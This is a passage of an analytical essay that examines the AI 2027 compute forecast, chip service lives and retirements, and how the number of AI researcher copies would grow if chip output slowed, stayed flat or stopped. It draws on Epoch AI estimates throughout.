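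Growth in the use of agents does not measure growth in research either. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at outside customers' prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Their output may have grown much more slowly than their use, because they may be giving agents less valuable tasks or running several attempts to get one useful answer. The world's agent capacity, growing 4.6-fold a year, doubles only every five and a half months, so OpenAI's researchers can keep increasing their use this fast only while it is a small share of the total.

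If the model and the kind of research stay the same, the number of agents is still a better measure of growth than peak arithmetic. Once laboratories switch to a larger model, the calculation has to account for the agents that the old chips can no longer run and the extra work that each remaining agent does.

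## The AI 2027 compute forecast, and what happens when chip output slows

The compute forecast that accompanies AI 2027 covers the steps from producing chips to running copies of an AI researcher. Romeo Dean published it in April 2025 as background to the scenario, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. He expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. The leading AI company would use about 1 million of those to run AI researchers.

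### How many chips the forecast retires

Dean multiplies two trends to get this growth rate. Each year, chips do 1.35 times as much computing per unit of area, and factories produce 1.65 times as much chip area. The factories that make the processors had spare capacity, because AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in 2023. Capacity was scarcer for making fast memory and joining it to the processor. Dean expected capacity for both steps to double every year, then divided that factor of two by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

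| Year | Output | Stock at end of year | Implied retirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 | 5 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 2025 | 11 | 18 | 1.5 |
| 2026 | 25 | 40 | 3 |
| 2027 | 60 | 100 | 0 |

*Millions of H100e. The stock at the start of 2023 was 2 million. The last column is the previous stock plus output, minus the new stock.*

The forecast calls the stock "cumulative", but Dean subtracted some retired chips. A footnote gives chips a usable life of roughly four years, and the stock reaches 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, while a running total of everything produced would reach 105 million. The zero in the last row is probably due to rounding, since a strict four-year life would leave 101 million.

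Retirements therefore lower the final stock by about 5%, equivalent to a three-week delay. The effect is small because the forecast ends before any large vintage reaches four years old and retires. The 11 million H100e from 2025 would leave service in 2029, and the 60 million from 2027 would leave in 2031.

### From chips to copies of a researcher

AI 2027 forecasts that the leading company will have an average of 15 million H100e in the last quarter of 2027 and use 6% of them, roughly 1 million, to run AI researchers. It then measures capacity by memory speed instead of arithmetic speed, because memory speed limits how fast a model can generate text. Dean assumes the company has designed its own inference chip with the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s and the memory speed of 200. One million H100e equals 10,000 of these chips in arithmetic speed.

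The number of AI researchers they can run depends on how fast each one has to generate tokens. Dean's example has 1,000 chips and a model with 10 trillion parameters, which takes up 5 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory. After the model and 1.8 terabytes set aside for other purposes, 11 terabytes are left for the agents' caches. A session of 20,000 tokens needs 25 gigabytes of cache, so 440 copies fit on one chip. To write one token for each copy, the chip has to read the model and all the caches, a total of 16 terabytes. It reads 720 terabytes a second, so each copy gets 45 tokens a second.

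The company could also spread the model over ten chips and run only ten copies on them. These chips would read about 5.3 terabytes per token at ten times the speed.

| Arrangement of 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip per model, 440 copies each | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| Ten chips per model, 10 copies each | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

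The fast researchers think 30 times as quickly, but the same chips produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens. Dean expects the company to choose something in between. It runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in the first quarter of 2027, about 20 times human thinking speed, and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second in the last. (The forecast's summary is more optimistic about the end of the year, with about a million copies at 50 times human speed.)

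Total token output grows 3.7-fold between those two quarters because the chips available for research grow 2.5-fold and each chip produces 1.5 times as many tokens, partly because the model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion. In the equation for researcher-equivalents, the 2.5 is the growth in K × s and the 1.5 is the growth in w. In this scenario w would actually grow much more, because the models progress from superhuman programmers to systems far beyond any human researcher. Without the forecast's chip retirements, the company could run about 630,000 copies instead of 600,000. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about a chip and a model that did not yet exist.

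Dean also limits s. The share of the company's computing power that runs AI researchers rises from 1% in 2024 to 6% in early 2027, then stays there. More researchers would need more experiments to work on, but running those researchers would take computing power away from the experiments. He raises the experiments' share from 4% to 35% over the same three years.

### The forecast and the chips sold since

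The forecast put the world's stock at 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, between Epoch AI's estimates of 20 million sold and about 16 million in operation. Dean was close, although he started too high and expected slower growth than occurred. He put the stock at 8.5 million at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's sales figures up to then add up to about 6.9 million.

No newer total seems to be public, but it can be roughly estimated from the growth rate. Sales total 12 to 12.7 million H100e by mid-2025, depending on how much of the later correction to Amazon's chips falls before that date. Epoch AI found that total computing power grew 2.6-fold over the next year, which implies 31 to 33 million sold by mid-2026. If chips start running three months after they are sold, 25 or 26 million were running by then. Dean's path is at about 27 million at that point.

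Dean's estimate for the leading company has also held up. He forecast that it would have 1.6 million H100e around the start of 2026, or 9% of a total of 18 million, and Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million. Spending has risen faster than Dean expected. He forecast $600 billion for AI data centers in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, whereas Josh You expected AI capital expenditure to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion during 2026.

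These checks say little about chip lifetimes, which hardly affect the total while sales grow this fast.

### If output stops growing

The lifetime matters more if growth ends. The calculations from here on are simple arithmetic, not part of Dean's forecast. Suppose that chip output has grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time and then stays at its latest yearly rate. After t years of flat output, as long as t is less than the service life L, the stock is:

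stock ÷ output = t + (1 − e^(−g × (L − t))) ÷ g

Here g is the old growth rate, ln 2.5. The first term counts the chips made since output went flat, and the second counts the older chips still in service. Once t reaches L, all the older chips are gone and the stock stays at L years of output.

The table starts with the fleets from the earlier comparison, which could run 100,000 AI researchers with six-year lives and 94,000 with three-year lives:

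| Years of flat output | Growth in the year, 6-year life | AI researchers | Growth in the year, 3-year life | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100,000 | – | 94,000 |
| 1 | 1.91 times | 191,000 | 1.88 times | 176,000 |
| 2 | 1.47 times | 282,000 | 1.39 times | 244,000 |
| 3 | 1.31 times | 370,000 | 1.13 times | 276,000 |
| 4 | 1.22 times | 452,000 | None | 276,000 |
| 5 | 1.15 times | 520,000 | None | 276,000 |
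| 6 | 1.06 times | 552,000 | None | 276,000 |
| Whole period | 5.5 times | | 2.9 times | |

*The share of the stock given to research and the work done per unit of computing power stay the same.*

The number of researchers nearly doubles in the first year in both fleets, even though chip output no longer grows. After years of 2.5-fold annual growth, the stock of chips equals only about one year of output at the current rate, so another year at that rate adds almost as many again.

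The stock of chips keeps growing until retirements equal output. In the six-year fleet, the chips retired in the first year of flat output were made when output was tiny, so replacing them takes 0.7% of production. Replacement takes 10% in the fourth year, 65% in the sixth and all of production from the seventh year on. In the three-year fleet, it already takes 10% in the first year, and the stock stops growing after the third. Service life therefore determines how long the number of AI researchers keeps growing after chip output levels off. It also affects the final number, since the six-year fleet ends up twice as large as the three-year fleet.

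In the first year, the two fleets grow by 91% and 88%, so data on the total stock would barely distinguish them, as is the case now.

### If output falls

Output could also fall, for example because cloud companies can no longer raise money for new chips. A sudden halt is possible too, since, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes, a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them. The table shows both cases, again after long growth of 2.5-fold a year:

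| Years after the change | Output halves, 6-year life | Output halves, 3-year life | Output stops, 6-year life | Output stops, 3-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 94 |
| 1 | 145 | 130 | 99 | 84 |
| 2 | 190 | 152 | 98 | 60 |
| 3 | 232 | 138 | 94 | 0 |
| 4 | 268 | 138 | 84 | 0 |
| 5 | 290 | 138 | 60 | 0 |
| 6 | 276 | 138 | 0 | 0 |

*Thousands of AI researchers. After it halves, output stays at the lower rate.*

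If output halves, the fleets still grow by 45% and 39% in the following year. Both later shrink slightly, when the chips from the last boom year retire and output is too low to replace them all.

If output stops completely, the six-year fleet loses 2% of its researchers in two years, while the three-year fleet loses 36%. A year later the three-year fleet has none left. No operator would scrap its last working chips just because they were three years old, so the last column mainly shows that a fixed service life is a poor assumption in a shortage.

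### When the large vintages retire

The same delay applies to the chips that companies are buying now. The sales in this table come from Epoch AI's figures and its total for the end of 2025, except that the 2026 number assumes 2.5-fold growth:

| Vintage | Sales, millions of H100e | Retires with a 3-year life | With a 4-year life | With a 6-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 |
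| 2024 | 5.3 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 2025 | 13 | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 |
| 2026 | 33 | 2029 | 2030 | 2032 |

*Installation delays would move each retirement a few months later.*

If chips last three years, the industry has to replace 33 million H100e in 2029, more than one and a half times everything it had sold by the end of 2025. That would be easy if output were still growing 2.5-fold a year, because output in 2029 would be more than 15 times as large as in 2026. But if sales had stayed at the 2026 level, all the chips sold in 2029 would be replacements. If chips last six years, this would happen in 2032 instead.

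Forecasts that ignore chip retirements will therefore become increasingly inaccurate if output slows before the end of the decade. The error would first appear in 2028 or 2029 if chips last three years, or in 2031 or 2032 if they last six.

### How soon output growth could slow

AI 2027 forecasts that growth in chip area will slow from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, when AI chips begin to use up the capacity of the processor factories. If computing power per unit of area still improved 1.35-fold a year, the total computing power of new chips would grow 1.69-fold a year.

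Dean's numbers show why the old rate would be hard to sustain. He estimates that TSMC's two most advanced types of production line could make about 70 million H100-sized chips in 2023, and that their capacity grows by about 15% a year. The forecast includes 25 million AI chips of that size in 2027. For computing output to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total area of AI chips would have to grow 1.85-fold a year. By 2031, AI chips would need more than the whole capacity of those lines, which also make chips for phones and other computers. TSMC can build newer lines, so this isn't a hard limit, but it would have to build much faster than before.

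Money may run short earlier. According to a June 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Companies can borrow to cover the difference, but lenders and shareholders then have a say in how fast they expand. You sees no guarantee that rapid growth in spending will continue after 2026, and he expects the leading laboratories to slow down within a few years unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

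The market research firm IDC forecasts that yearly investment in AI infrastructure will pass $1 trillion by 2029, up from $318 billion in 2025, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. That is growth of about 33% a year, less than half the 70% that Epoch AI reports for the large cloud companies, though IDC and Epoch AI probably count different kinds of spending. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, as they have in the past, computing output would grow about 1.7-fold a year under IDC's forecast, almost the same as Dean's rate for the years after 2027. The 33% and 1.7-fold figures are minimums, because IDC forecasts that investment will exceed $1 trillion.

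None of these forecasts has output going flat, and Epoch AI's sales figures show no clear slowdown since 2024.

### A flat number of chips is not flat output

The flat case is also stricter than it sounds, because computing output can grow even if factories make the same number of chips. Epoch AI calculated that a dollar spent on GB300s at the end of 2025 bought 2.3 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on H100s or H200s. A company that spends the same amount every year can therefore replace its old chips and still increase its computing power. According to You, flat spending could keep the whole industry's stock of computing power growing for years.

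If chip area stopped growing but chips improved 1.35-fold a year, the stock would grow as in the third row below:

| Output after the change | Growth of the stock in 6 years, 6-year life | 3-year life | Extra stock with 6-year lives at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 244 times | 244 times | 6% |
| Slows to 1.69-fold a year | 39 times | 34 times | 21% |
| Slows to 1.35-fold a year | 15 times | 12 times | 41% |
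| Stays flat | 5.5 times | 2.9 times | 100% |
| Halves, then stays flat | 2.8 times | 1.5 times | 100% |

In every row, the slowdown has a much larger effect than the service life. Going from 2.5-fold to 1.69-fold growth reduces the stock after six years by a factor of more than six, whereas assuming a service life of three years instead of six reduces it by less than a fifth. But the service life is no longer negligible. At 1.35-fold growth, it changes the number of AI researchers by 41%, a difference that takes more than a year of growth to make up.

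The improvement of 1.35-fold a year may not continue either. Dean expects such gains to become harder, and part of the recent progress came from using shorter numbers, in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which can only be shortened so far.

### Growth without more computing power

Once chips are retired as fast as new ones are made, a longer service life no longer adds to the stock. The number of AI researchers then grows only if chip output rises again, a larger share of the stock runs AI researchers, or each unit of computing power does more work.

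Starting from Dean's 6%, raising the share of a company's computing power used by AI researchers could sustain 2.5-fold annual growth for only about three years. By then they would use all of it, leaving none for customers, training or experiments. Raising the share from 6% to 12% would double the number of researchers once, which is as much as a fleet with flat chip output eventually gains if chips last six years instead of three.

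Software has no such obvious ceiling. Suppose that better software doubles the work per unit of computing power each year, which is almost exactly GATE's starting rate, and that output stays flat:

| Years of flat output | 6-year life | 6-year life with better software | 3-year life | 3-year life with better software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 94,000 | 94,000 |
| 3 | 370,000 | 3.0 million | 276,000 | 2.2 million |
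| 6 | 552,000 | 35 million | 276,000 | 18 million |
| 9 | 552,000 | 283 million | 276,000 | 141 million |

*Researcher-equivalents.*

AI research labor grew 5-fold a year while chip output grew 2.5-fold a year. Once retirements have caught up with output, labor still grows exponentially, but only 2-fold a year. The whole effect of the chips' service life amounts to one year of software progress. If software improved by only 20% a year, the three-year fleet would need almost four years to catch up.

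The size of the software gain therefore matters more than the service life, but it is harder to measure. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. These price declines reflect better chips and lower profit margins as well as better software. They also concern tasks that cheaper models have learned to do, which may not include research. Software progress also depends on experiments, so it might slow once the number of chips running them stops growing.

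### Service lives that change with scarcity

A fixed service life is the weakest assumption in these calculations, because owners decide when to retire a chip partly by how much it earns. If chip output slows while demand keeps rising, old chips earn more, so owners have a reason to keep them longer.

The effect could be large. A chip's rent covers its running cost for about:

economic life = ln(first year's rent ÷ yearly running cost) ÷ rate at which the rent falls

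The hypothetical chip from the section on rents earned five times its running cost in its first year. Its rent fell by 28% a year (a continuous rate of 0.32), so its economic life was five years. If a shortage slowed the fall to 10% a year, its economic life would be about 15 years, but breakdowns or missing software support would probably put it out of use sooner.

Suppose that owners who had been retiring chips after three years switch to six when output goes flat. They retire nothing for the next three years, and the number of AI researchers rises from 94,000 to 186,000, 278,000 and then 370,000. Their fleet is then the same as if they had always kept chips for six years, because any chips they retired before the switch would have reached the six-year limit by then. The three-year column is therefore too pessimistic for a slowdown caused by a lack of new chips. The relevant lifetime in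 that case is how long chips could last if their owners wanted to keep them, not how long they last today.

Events in 2026 support this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's older Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100e, while xAI expanded Colossus 2, so the older chips stayed in service after their original user moved to newer equipment. Long contracts can also keep chips in use. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power for long periods, so the chips stay in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

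A slowdown caused by weak demand would instead shorten chip lives. Rents would fall toward running costs, and owners would switch off the least efficient chips first. The three-year column of the table in which output halves covers this case.

If electricity limits growth, high rents do not keep old chips in service either, and replacing them sooner would increase the amount of AI research labor, as in the fleet with a fixed power supply. A forecaster who expects chip output to slow therefore needs to know why before choosing a service life.
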